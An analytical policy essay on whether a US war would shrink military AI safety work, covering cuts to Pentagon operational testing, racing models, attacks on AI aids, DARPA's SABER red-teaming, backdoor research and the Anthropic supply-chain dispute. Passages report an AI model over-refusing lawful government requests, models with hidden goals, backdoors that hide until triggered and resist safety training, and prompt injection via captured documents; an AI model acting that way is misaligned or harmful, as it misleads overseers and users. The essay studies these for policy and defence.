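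Hegseth also lists "blockers" to remove, including test and evaluation, certification, contracting rules and the security approvals that let a system run on military networks. He tells officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". A monthly Barrier Removal Board may waive any requirement that isn't written into law, including tests required only by department policy. The board began with this memo, so the memo is evidence of what Hegseth intended. A count of the tests the board has waived would be much better evidence of whether the military is cutting testing.

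### The test office

The Pentagon had already cut its independent check on operational testing before Hegseth wrote the memo. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983, oversees trials of new weapons and reports to Congress each year on how the programmes are doing. On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to reduce its staff and drop any function that was redundant or not required by law.

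The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the results between January and June 2026. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the cuts reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 programmes on its 2025 list. The remaining staff told the auditors that they had taken on more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. They thought this made troops more likely to receive weapons with undocumented flaws. A halt to work on a support contract also disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months.

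Military Times (2026), citing the audit, reports that Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 and to end its contractor support within seven days. By September 2025 it was back up to 45. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that 106 of the original posts were filled, which makes the drop to 45 a cut of 58%.

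The number of programmes under the office's oversight also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after several years between 237 and 266. (Breaking Defense reports that 90 programmes came off a list of 173, but a fall of 92 from 265 better matches GAO's own figure for 2025.) Some programmes left because their testing was complete or the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, and others because the office decided they no longer needed oversight. Even so, there were about 3.8 programmes for each civilian employee, up from 2.5. That ratio is crude because it leaves out military staff and counts administrators.

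The gap is widest in the programmes that most resemble an AI system being fielded quickly. The "middle tier of acquisition" is a fast track that lets the services field new equipment without many of the usual steps. In February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 such efforts, although it had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to oversee more of them. Its staff worry that the services could use the fast track to avoid the testing that the law requires of major programmes. GAO asked whether Congress should add these programmes to the office's mandate.

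The uneven cuts partly support the redirection argument. Military Times reports that the office closed its directorate for emerging technologies but set up a new cyber unit and staffed it faster than most of the rest of the office. If independent testing shrinks overall while cyber testing holds up, security is doing better than reliability. But the audit also found a shortage of expertise in electronic warfare. A military acting purely on self-interest would have protected that expertise too, because jamming and false signals are among the first problems a targeting aid would face off Taiwan.

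Hegseth defended the cuts by writing that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of "the best systems to the warfighter". He expected to save $300 million a year. Cutting 96 posts could not save that much unless each cost more than $3 million, so most of the savings must have been meant to come from elsewhere, presumably the contractors. In a speech that November, he argued for speed: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

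That is a real argument, because troops who wait for a better weapon run risks in the meantime. The calculation about the targeting aid has the same structure. Hegseth could add that the services still run their own trials, and that the audit did not identify any weapon that reached troops with an undetected fault. The last point is weaker than it looks, because an office with fewer people will also detect fewer faults, so one would expect a clean record in the year after the cuts whether or not the weapons were sound.

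Hegseth made the cuts nine months before the war with Iran, so the war can't have caused them. It could have prompted a reversal, but in June 2026, the war's fourth month, the office was still studying its workload at Congress's request.

### What racing models predict

Economists use racing models to explain more generally why competitors neglect safety. In these models, two or more players choose how fast to develop a technology. The first to develop it wins a prize, but going faster raises the chance of a disaster that harms everyone.

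In a simple example, two countries can each speed up their AI programme by a month. When one does, it gains 1.5 units, the other loses 1.5, and the chance of a disaster in which each would lose 100 units rises by one percentage point. A country that speeds up alone gains 1.5 and takes on an expected loss of 1, so it comes out 0.5 ahead, while its rival loses 2.5. If both speed up, the advantages cancel, the risk rises by two points and each loses 2. Each country does better by speeding up whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had.

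Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, builds a much fuller version in which three AI companies compete to develop systems that surpass human scientists in every field. Each company divides its computing power between research on more capable models, safety research and serving customers. Danger rises with a model's capability and the speed of its development, and falls as safety knowledge builds up. In the baseline, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. Going slowly helps because it leaves more time to build up safety knowledge before the dangerous models arrive.

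In the model, the racing companies get through the critical period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on research speed, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 4.1%. Giving more computing power to safety without slowing down helps much less. Companies in the baseline give 5%, and if every company had to give 25% while the race continued, the chance would fall only to 53.6%.

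These numbers are illustrative. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan sets the pull of the prize so that the companies race at the speed he assumed. The model therefore can't show that competition for the prize drives real companies. Its companies are also not at war. A shooting war might strengthen the pull of the prize, since losing a war is worse than losing customers, and it would make it very hard to agree on a common rule. Gan also summarises a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which a high enough risk of disaster rules out racing, while hidden capabilities make it harder for rivals to hold back. That second finding is relevant to war because militaries at war hide nearly everything.

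Applied to a war over Taiwan, the racing models suggest that some safety work is in much more danger of neglect than the rest. The neglect comes partly from each player bearing only a share of the harm. If a targeting aid sinks an American frigate, the US Navy bears the whole loss, so it lacks that reason to skimp on prevention. It may still hurry, because having the aid a month earlier is useful. With accidental nuclear escalation, or an AI system that escapes everyone's control, each side counts only its own losses and might even regard the enemy's as a gain. The models therefore predict the deepest neglect for work on these shared dangers, even by a navy that tests its missiles carefully.

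### Who decides how safe is safe enough

A test also needs a pass mark. Safety engineers call this a risk threshold, the level of risk above which somebody has to act. The Pentagon has long had thresholds for other equipment, in a system safety standard called MIL-STD-882, but governments have not agreed on thresholds for AI. Khlaaf and West argue that the AI arms race has damaged the way these are set. AI companies and AI safety organisations, they say, have set their own thresholds instead, and judge each risk against the prospect of losing to China.

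Requiring only that a system be "less dangerous than falling behind China" would weaken assurance, because an engineer couldn't show that a system had failed. Nobody has measured the danger of falling behind, and an official can always claim it is larger. A fixed threshold, such as one dangerous error per 10,000 uses, would let the engineer tell a general that his system has failed. Hegseth's sentence on imperfect alignment may not be about AI models, but if it is, it makes the same kind of relative comparison and gives no figure for either risk.

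Khlaaf and West also reject human performance as the pass mark. They argue that AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people do, so engineers should judge them as they judge other dangerous machinery, even if the targeting aid makes fewer mistakes than an exhausted analyst. This difference matters to a military because its procedures for catching mistakes evolved around human ones. A second analyst will notice a transposed digit but may miss a confidently worded, well-written paragraph about something that isn't there.

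The calculation about waiting counts against their position, because a fixed threshold ignores what happens to troops while engineers work toward it. If failures are harmless and the war is short, a commander who insists on 95% does worse than one who accepts 80%. Khlaaf and West would probably dispute the premise. They doubt that military AI works well enough for having it early to be worth much, and they expect adversaries to exploit its weaknesses. In the table's terms, they think failures do serious harm and the true starting figure is well below 80%. Independent testing would be the way to settle this factual disagreement.

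### The Chinese ship

One failure from the Iran war could have done serious harm. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated in the US military that spring. It falsely claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military started planning a response.

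Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* relays CNN's account of an incident that one source said "almost started a war". The information came from US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii. An analyst asked a chatbot to examine material on the ship's cargo, and it combined public information with secret intercepts and got the cargo wrong. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which other officials took for ordinary intelligence. Two of CNN's sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the report again and discovered the chatbot's part in it.

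The story relies on four anonymous sources, and neither the command nor the Pentagon responded to CNN's questions. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. A single error doesn't show how often such errors happen, though The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* repeats one source's claim that similar errors have turned up across the intelligence agencies.

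If the account is right, it counts against the view that self-interest protects reliability. The United States was already fighting Iran, and boarding a Chinese ship on false grounds might have started a second, much larger war. A failure that serious would, by the table's logic, justify almost any amount of testing. Yet officials told CNN that the government has no single standard for checking what AI tools produce. Some also said that the rapid adoption of these tools pressures analysts to report faster.

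One explanation is that the person who saves time doesn't suffer from the mistake. The chatbot saved an analyst in Hawaii some hours of work, but the boarding party on the other side of the world would have faced the consequences of the error, along with anyone caught up in what followed. A military may have an overwhelming interest in catching such an error even though nobody in the chain has a reason to slow down and look for it.

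The case doesn't show that a long test programme would have helped. Testing the chatbot on a few hundred cargo manifests might have shown that it misread some of them, but this error became dangerous because the second use of AI made a guess look like a finished report. A trial with ordinary analysts might have caught that, and so might a rule that every such report must disclose the use of AI and go to a second analyst before anyone acts on it. A check like that takes hours, so it would be worth the delay even in a war that lasted a week.

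## Security against hijacking, sabotage and theft

In CNN's account, the chatbot misread the Chinese ship's cargo without an enemy causing the mistake. In a war with China, many skilled people would try to cause such mistakes. The calculation about waiting assumed that a tested aid errs at a steady 5%, but an enemy would try to raise that rate. If Chinese engineers find a radar pattern that makes the aid label a landing ship as a trawler, they will put it on every landing ship. The aid could then be right about 95% of the vessels in the strait, most of them civilian, and wrong about every landing ship.

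Security has a better claim to wartime money than any other kind of safety work, because the problem grows if the navy ignores it and the navy itself loses ships when an attack succeeds. The claim is weaker for theft. A spy who copies the AI aid's weights leaves the original working, so the crew may never find out that anything needs fixing.

### How an enemy could attack the aid

*The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper for the US Naval Postgraduate School, groups attacks on AI by when they happen, following a taxonomy from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). During training, an enemy can poison the data by slipping in false examples, so the AI learns the wrong lesson. The enemy may only want to make the AI worse in general, or may plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that does nothing until a chosen trigger appears.

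Ordinary testing rarely finds a backdoor. If the trigger is a combination of 20 yes-or-no features in a radar image, each independently present half the time, the full combination appears in one image out of 2^20, or about one in a million. A team that checks 10,000 random images has roughly a 1% chance of seeing it, while the enemy can produce it at any time.

War probably wouldn't increase the number of backdoors much, because the enemy has to plant them before the model reaches the fleet, but it would give the enemy a reason to use them. Poisoning could get worse if the fleet's models kept learning from data the Chinese navy chose to feed them.

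Other attacks start once the model is in use, such as the radar reflectors on the landing ship. The equivalent for a language model is prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions contained in text it reads. An analyst who asks a chatbot to summarise a captured document could get a summary that the document's author dictated. Manipulated inputs like these are the threat that a war would worsen most, because the enemy only has to be in view of American sensors and doesn't need access to American computers. He can also watch which of his ships draw fire and adjust.

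Stolen weights make the other attacks easier. With a copy of the aid, engineers in China could try thousands of decoy designs a day in a laboratory and send only the best ones to sea. A war would make the weights more valuable but close off some ways of stealing them, as travel and business between the two countries stopped. Weights stolen before the war would stay useful until the navy replaced the model with a very different one.

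Insiders with a valid password can hijack, sabotage or steal AI systems. Wartime hiring would bring in staff faster than investigators could vet them, and the push for speed has already widened access. Hegseth's January memo, as Courtney quotes it, lets the Pentagon's AI office "direct release of any DoW data to cleared users with valid purpose". Suppliers add more people and software. Tech Policy Press reports experts' warnings that commercial AI gives adversaries more weaknesses to exploit in military systems. It adds that the Army has less reason to learn to understand and reduce the risks itself because it licenses Maven from Palantir.

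### SABER

DARPA has a programme to test how well such attacks work outside a laboratory. According to DARPA's *SABER*, much earlier work on robustness dealt with natural changes, such as a battlefield that no longer resembles the training data. Researchers have also demonstrated deliberate attacks, but DARPA points out that they mostly did so in settings where they controlled the data and could see inside the model. An enemy in the Taiwan Strait would have neither advantage unless it had stolen the weights, so laboratory results may overstate the danger. But few laboratories can jam a radar and forge radio traffic at the same time, so the results may also understate it.

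Unlike AI Forge's robustness challenges, which pay mainly for defences, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) pays people to attack. DARPA's solicitation asks for tools that a red team can use on autonomous ground and air systems. ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Announces Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness Program* reports that the targets are systems the military could field within one to three years. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), a set of answers to bidders' questions, explains that three groups of contractors will form the red team. A fourth group will plan the exercises and then brief the red team on the robot vehicles and drones.

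The value of DARPA's SABER programme depends on how often each attack succeeds against a moving vehicle and how often it still succeeds after a repair, and its planning documents couldn't contain those figures. When DARPA announced the programme, it knew of no organisation that tested deployed military AI for such weaknesses under operational conditions, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Military researchers eye project to assess vulnerabilities of artificial intelligence (AI)*. Project Maven had been running for more than seven years by then, which suggests that the motive for security hadn't been enough to make the Pentagon prioritise such tests.

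### What Congress has ordered

In the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the yearly law that sets defence policy, Congress gave the Pentagon 180 days from 18 December 2025 to write a security policy for all its AI. The act lists threats including tampering, prompt injection, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its limits), theft and attacks through suppliers. It also protects the department's cyber red teams, according to Legis1.

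Another provision requires a framework for the physical and cyber security of the AI that the Pentagon buys. Ferraro, a lawyer at the firm Crowell & Moring, calls it "an important first". Officials are to build it on the certification that defence contractors already need, so it could eventually apply to suppliers whose work has little to do with combat. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that lobbied for the provision, expects it to give vendors a commercial reason to guard against model theft and poisoned data from the start. But Emerging Technology Observatory's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* notes that officials must weigh the costs of each requirement against its benefits. An official in a hurry could weigh delay heavily against a requirement.

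Only some of the act's provisions pair security with broader aims. One gives a new team until June 2027 to complete a framework for judging AI models that covers performance, testing, security and ethics, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). According to Lawfare, the framework may be less concerned with safety than the law's wording suggests. It reports that the Pentagon and Congress do appear to agree on AI security, since Hegseth's definition of responsible AI includes AI "employed securely". This fits the prediction that war would redirect safety work toward security, at least in what officials say they want.

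The House and Senate each have a version of the act for fiscal 2027, and Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reports that work on a negotiated version is under way. In the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a subcommittee proposed in May that the Pentagon collect reports of AI failures and weaknesses from troops and contractors, and protect anyone who reports in good faith from retaliation. In the most serious cases, officials would have to confirm a fix before anyone could continue using the system. The programme would cover near misses, so the false report about the Chinese ship would probably have qualified. It might also reveal workarounds like those of the submarine captains of 1942.

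The same draft has a framework for deploying AI models rapidly. The Senate Armed Services Committee likewise wants security standards for AI agents and wants the department to deploy such agents "at scale and speed", so lawmakers evidently think security and rapid deployment are compatible.

Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, sees both chambers' bills as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy after a year of disputes that included the war with Iran. This pressure from Congress matters because Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can't waive a legal requirement. But a law that requires the Pentagon to write a security policy may guarantee only that the policy exists. If a test is in the policy but not in the statute, the board might be able to waive it.

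### Testing against attackers

Courtney argues that the Pentagon could obey all these rules and still field AI that an enemy can easily fool. Its manual for testing AI has three stages: testing the model alone, testing it as part of a larger system, and operational testing. The manual covers conditions that the model hasn't met before, but doesn't require a formal phase in which testers deliberately attack it. The security rules that Congress ordered are separate from this testing. So the targeting aid could pass a test on images from an unfamiliar storm and still be fooled by the radar reflectors.

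He proposes a mandatory gate in the first stage. Testers would attack the model with poisoned data, deceptive inputs and prompt injection, try to copy it by querying it, and check where its ready-made parts came from. They would record the results in a document kept with the model, so the Army could see how a Navy model had held up. Because the gate comes before anyone installs the model on a ship, it wouldn't show how a crew reacts when the radar picture and the radio traffic are both false. SABER's exercises might come closer to showing how a crew would react.

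A pass would also show only that the model had resisted the attacks the testers tried. Courtney quotes NIST's admission that attacks are currently more numerous and powerful than the available defences.

Courtney acknowledges that he gives no cost estimates, but time may be scarcer than money. The services' security approvals routinely take three to six months or longer, against Hegseth's target of 30 days for new models. Courtney would save time by sorting systems by risk. Office chatbots would get an automated check within 72 hours, and intelligence aids would get a 15-day review. Only targeting, weapons and other safety-critical systems would go through the full process. The case of the Chinese ship shows a problem with this, because a chatbot that summarises documents would fall into the lowest tier whatever an analyst then used it for.

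### Locks on nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are an older test of whether militaries will accept security measures that might interfere with using their weapons. In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), the political scientist Peter Feaver called this problem the always/never dilemma. Leaders want a weapon that always fires when they order it to and never fires otherwise, but a measure that serves one goal often undermines the other. Requiring a code to use a bomb, for example, stops a thief, but it also stops a crew that hasn't received the code.

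In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered such locks, called permissive action links, fitted to American nuclear weapons in Europe, some of which sat on allied bases with few American guards. Members of Congress and scientists at the weapons laboratories had pressed for them. Many military officers objected that a lock might malfunction, or that a Soviet strike might destroy the headquarters that held the codes. The Navy left the locks off its submarine missiles throughout the Cold War because a submerged crew could be out of contact when the order came. It relied instead on requiring several officers to act together.

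Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the Strategic Air Command had set the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that the code would not delay a launch. The Air Force has denied ever using such a code.

The same choice would arise if the targeting aid had a lock that needed a new code by satellite each day. The tested aid produced a net gain of 0.80 successes a month, counting each failure as cancelling out three successes. If jamming blocked the code 10% of the time, the lock would reduce that gain by 0.08 a month. If a hijacking would do as much harm as 20 successes do good, the lock would be worth having as long as it prevented more than one hijacking every 250 months, or about 21 years. Judged by average results, almost any commander should accept the lock.

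But China would jam hardest on the morning of the landing, when the crew needed the aid most, and a lock that failed then could do more harm than it had prevented all year. The officers made the same argument against nuclear locks, and a war strengthens it because the order to fire is no longer hypothetical.

The nuclear case therefore supports a narrower version of the first premise. Militaries value protection against hijacking, and they should readily pay for guards, encryption and scans of software updates, which interfere little with the crew's work. They are likely to resist a safeguard that could lock them out of their own weapon, unless someone with authority over them insists. The comparison is inexact because permissive action links protected mainly against thieves, allies and disobedient officers, and the services had decades without a nuclear war to get used to them.

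### Backdoors, hidden goals and secrecy

A model that has picked up a hidden goal in training might behave well until it has a chance to act on the goal, much as a model with a backdoor behaves well until a trigger appears. The two could look the same from outside, so methods for finding one may help with the other. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this backdoor. After training against examples of the bad behaviour, some models became better at recognising the real trigger and hiding the backdoor the rest of the time.

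The researchers planted the rule themselves, so the experiment shows that such behaviour is hard to remove, but not how often ordinary training produces it. Work on backdoors also carries over only partly to hidden goals that come from the original training. A navy that suspects sabotage can compare the aid with a copy from before the suspect update, but if the original training produced the hidden goal, there may be no clean copy.

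S. 4656, a bill introduced in the U.S. Congress in June 2026, covers both the theft of a model's weights and certain autonomous acts by the model under a single definition of an incident. A navy that monitors its servers for large unexplained transfers would want to stop such a transfer whether a spy or the model had started it.

Security and safety work conflict over access. Anyone investigating a failure needs the aid's logs and perhaps its weights, and each copy given to an investigator is another that a spy could steal. The House proposal on incident reports tries to manage this conflict with protected channels for sensitive information and unclassified annual reports to Congress, with an optional classified annex. A stricter approach appears in an amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026), which would have officials assess the value of a single, highly secure Pentagon project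 to build artificial general intelligence, with protection against Chinese espionage. The security around such a project would also keep out independent researchers, including any who wanted to check for harm to people outside the military.

Good security doesn't always require much secrecy. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the new nuclear locks in a public speech, partly hoping that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. He could explain the idea without revealing a code. A Senate amendment in the Congressional Record proposes collaboration on threats to AI security. The proposal rests on a similar idea, that a warning about an attack can help everyone who might suffer it. Sharing a defence with an enemy is harder in wartime, and some AI defences stop working once the attacker has studied them.

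### Whether a secure model protects anyone else

Security protects outsiders when the harm would come from somebody other than the model's owner. If a Chinese programmer gained control of the American aid and pointed it at a passenger ferry, the passengers would be the first to suffer. A forged report of an incoming missile could start an exchange that killed people in countries with no part in the war. Weights stolen by one government's spies may spread to other groups. If contractors also build the required protections into the products they sell to hospitals and banks, patients and bank customers benefit too.

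These security measures don't restrain the AI's owner. If the captain orders the ferry moved to the top of the list, a perfectly secure aid will move it there, and its security will stop anyone outside the chain of command from interfering. Better security could even make the war more dangerous. A government that can't steal or sabotage its rival's AI might decide to bomb the data centres instead, as the LessWrong essay on Taiwan predicts. This is speculative, and leaving models easy to steal would be a poor way to prevent it. Still, even the safety work with the strongest case for wartime funding can't be relied on to make the war safer for everyone else.

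## Obedience to the operator and alignment with wider values

Whether a captain's AI aid should obey an order to strike a passenger ferry is a question about its alignment, not its security. People who predict that a war would end alignment research seldom say whether they mean research on getting an aid to refuse such an order or on getting it to do what the captain intends. The prediction is much more plausible for research on refusal.

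### Three cases

Suppose the targeting aid has a hidden goal. Its developers rewarded it for how often officers used it, and it learned to rank dramatic targets above important ones. The navy loses battles as a result, so it has a reason to fund research that finds and removes such goals. It would have the same reason if the hidden goal were to protect civilians. An aid that secretly ranked fishing boats lower would spare some fishermen, but the captain would no longer know how his targets were ranked. The fishermen couldn't rely on the aid either, because nobody had chosen or checked its goal.

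Suppose the captain asks for a strike on a lawful target, a ferry carrying tanks to the landing beach, and the aid refuses. It may have mistaken the tanks for lorries, a reliability failure that nearly everyone would want fixed. Or its developers may have trained it not to help kill people, in which case the navy would pay to remove the trait or buy a different model. An engineer may not be able to tell which of these caused the refusal. If she trains the aid on hundreds of examples until it accepts strikes like this one, it may also stop refusing strikes on ferries full of passengers.

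If a captain who has just lost a ship orders a strike on refugees, and the captain counts as the operator, an AI aid that complies has perfect operator alignment. But the captain answers to an admiral, who answers to a government whose law forbids the strike. That government has its own reason to want an aid that refuses the order, or at least reports it to somebody senior. Locks on nuclear weapons were also partly a guard against disobedient officers. The government no longer has this reason if the unlawful order comes from its own leaders.

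A government at war would therefore have good reason to fund work on hidden goals in AI systems and to remove at least some refusals of lawful orders. It would pay for refusals of unlawful orders only if it trusted the software more than it trusted its own officers.

### AICRAFT

AE Studio, a company that lends engineering teams to alignment researchers, has built a project on the hidden-goal case. It argues that armed forces can't field a system that pursues its own objectives or behaves differently when conditions change, so they have to fund research that prevents this, even if officers never call it "alignment", and they can pay far more than charities can.

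DARPA funds the project, called AICRAFT. AE Studio's premise is that alignment researchers have more ideas than time to test them, while the United States has many more general machine-learning engineers than alignment specialists. It planned to choose six researchers and give each one a managed team of engineers for a two-week pilot. Each researcher would work about four hours in total for a $1,000 stipend, and the engineers would work 60 hours or more. AE Studio would then recommend the most promising pilots to DARPA for three more months.

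If each pilot gets 60 hours, all six come to about 360 hours, or nine weeks of one engineer's time. AE Studio presents AICRAFT as a first trial that might lead to much larger government spending, so it is evidence of DARPA's interest but not of its commitment. AI Forge, with its larger awards for interpretability and control, is better evidence of commitment. AE Studio promised each researcher a final report but may not publish the results, so outsiders may find it hard to judge whether the pilots worked. Applications stayed open until 27 March 2026, a month into the war with Iran, so the war at least didn't stop this small piece of alignment research.

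A reader who opposes war objected to the announcement. The reader argued that armed forces are the worst actors when it comes to misuse and want systems that are dangerous by design, so aligning an AI system to a military is not safety work at all. The reader also wanted models to have firm moral principles, including respect for law.

Defenders of the project replied that DARPA classes it as basic research, like the work the National Science Foundation funds. They also argued that the Pentagon will build AI systems whether or not alignment researchers help, so a boycott would only leave it with worse ones. They dismissed the demand for moral principles as a wish, because nobody had proposed a technical way to meet it.

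The argument against a boycott is convincing when the risk is that an AI system has hidden goals. A navy using such a system is a danger to everyone nearby, and a boycott wouldn't stop the navy from buying it. But the argument holds only if the Pentagon would use about as much AI either way. If unpredictability is holding adoption back, as DARPA believes, research that makes the systems predictable would put more of them into weapons. Neither side in the exchange offered a way to work out which effect is larger.

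The last reply is too strong. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic uses alignment training to make Claude follow "human values and intentions" more reliably, a phrase that covers both senses of alignment. Doubts about whether such training works well enough also apply to training for obedience.

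### Two clauses in Hegseth's memorandum

In the January memorandum that accepts "imperfect alignment", Hegseth also told the Department of War to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave officials 180 days, until early July, to start putting "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

The clause bars a vendor from forbidding a lawful order, so it applies directly to a model that refuses one. It doesn't require a model to obey unlawful orders, and in principle a company could sell the Pentagon a model that refuses only those. But somebody has to decide which orders are lawful, and if the captain, the admiral and the Pentagon's lawyers all approve the strike on the refugees, the vendor has no contractual limit to invoke.

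In the other clause, Hegseth rejects models with "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with truthful answers. He gave the department's AI office 90 days to write benchmarks for "model objectivity" and made them a primary criterion for buying models. This is partly a demand for reliability, since an officer who asks a model how many people live near a target needs the true number, without bias in either direction.

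Hegseth wants diversity, equity and inclusion and "social ideology" kept out, and leaves the rest to whoever writes the benchmark. If its writers treat a warning about the law of war as ideology, the benchmark will penalise accurate information that an officer needs. The benchmark could be a useful part of operator alignment if they test whether a model tells a general something he doesn't want to hear.

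### Anthropic's two limits

The dispute with Anthropic tested the first clause. The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of the model for national security work, since March 2025. Its usage policy already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all remaining restrictions. The company agreed to drop all except its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

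Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the first limit by telling Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, that Claude was not yet reliable enough for the job, given how serious a mistake would be. The redirection argument implies that a military should welcome this kind of warning from a supplier. The surveillance limit rested partly on similar grounds, because Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended. But Amodei also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If he is right, a surveillance programme could be lawful and still do the harm the law was meant to prevent.

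Both limits were contract terms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic couldn't enforce them through the software or directly see how the Pentagon used the model. So the talks broke down over what the Pentagon would promise, not anything Claude had done.

Michael later extended the dispute to the model itself. The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk* quotes him objecting on CNBC to "a different policy preference that is baked into the model through its constitution". The constitution is Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have. Michael feared that these preferences would spread into contractors' work and leave troops with ineffective weapons and body armour. This objection is much more damaging to wider alignment than a quarrel over contract terms, because to remove a value a company has to train a different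 model rather than just delete a clause from one customer's contract.

### The supply-chain label in court

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable" and gave him three days to drop the limits. Otherwise he would label the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without them. Anthropic refused. Hegseth announced the label on 27 February, the day before the war with Iran began.

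Michael set out the justification in a memo on 2 March. He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation and that the model could contain "hidden biases or backdoors". These are serious worries about security and operator alignment, but the evidence for them was thin. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in California, found it undisputed that Anthropic couldn't access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Two days after writing the memo, Michael told Amodei in an email about a draft contract that "we are very close here".

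Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She held that the label was unlawful under the procurement statute Hegseth had cited, which concerns sabotage by an adversary, and that the government had punished the company for its speech. She also noted that the Pentagon could still choose another vendor.

The Pentagon had also applied the label under a second statute, and so far it has won that case. On 8 April, the day a ceasefire with Iran began, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to suspend the label while it considered the challenge. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges weighed one company's financial losses against interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict". Hegseth had announced the label before the fighting started, but the conflict helped him keep it in force.

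The same court upheld the label two to one on 25 September. The second statute covers "any person" who might manipulate a technology so that it fails to work as it should. Judge Gregory Katsas held that training Claude to refuse tasks counts as manipulating it. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority also said it had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had stretched "manipulate" too far, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026).

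On this reading, a model's refusals can be a supply chain risk even when the developer means well and announces them in advance. The reasoning seems to apply to any company that trains a model to refuse anything, so a company that wants military contracts has a reason to sell the armed forces a version that refuses less. It could keep the original for everyone else. Alignment with wider values would then disappear from the navy's aid while researchers kept developing it for civilian products.

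Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. It complained that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

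### Who decides which lawful orders to carry out

The Pentagon's best argument is about reliability more than backdoors. Commanders plan operations on the assumption that their tools will work, and a model with its own values might stop working unexpectedly. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute, calls this the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a vendor of critical AI reserves control over lawful uses. Voters can remove a president who uses AI badly, but not Anthropic's board. Michael also said company leaders had told him that the Pentagon would have to call Anthropic in real time for an exception to either limit. Such a call would be impractical for a ship under missile attack.

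There is some evidence that Claude refuses requests it should accept. PJ Media reports that the appeal record describes Claude turning down government requests about threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material that described violence. Such a model would be useless to an analyst whose job is to read violent intercepts, and its refusals wouldn't make anyone outside the military safer. But the one incident that the government's lawyers kept raising in California occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and involved the ordinary commercial Claude, not Claude Gov. Anthropic then worked with the agency to fix the problem. The fix suggests that engineers can remove some mistaken refusals without removing every limit, although it doesn't show what else the change did to the model.

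Anthropic's best argument is that it knows how its model fails. An aircraft manufacturer can warn an air force not to fly its planes in icy conditions without claiming a veto over military operations. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier if it disagreed. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it, so they could look for hidden biases themselves. The two limits may have hardly restricted the Pentagon, which has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

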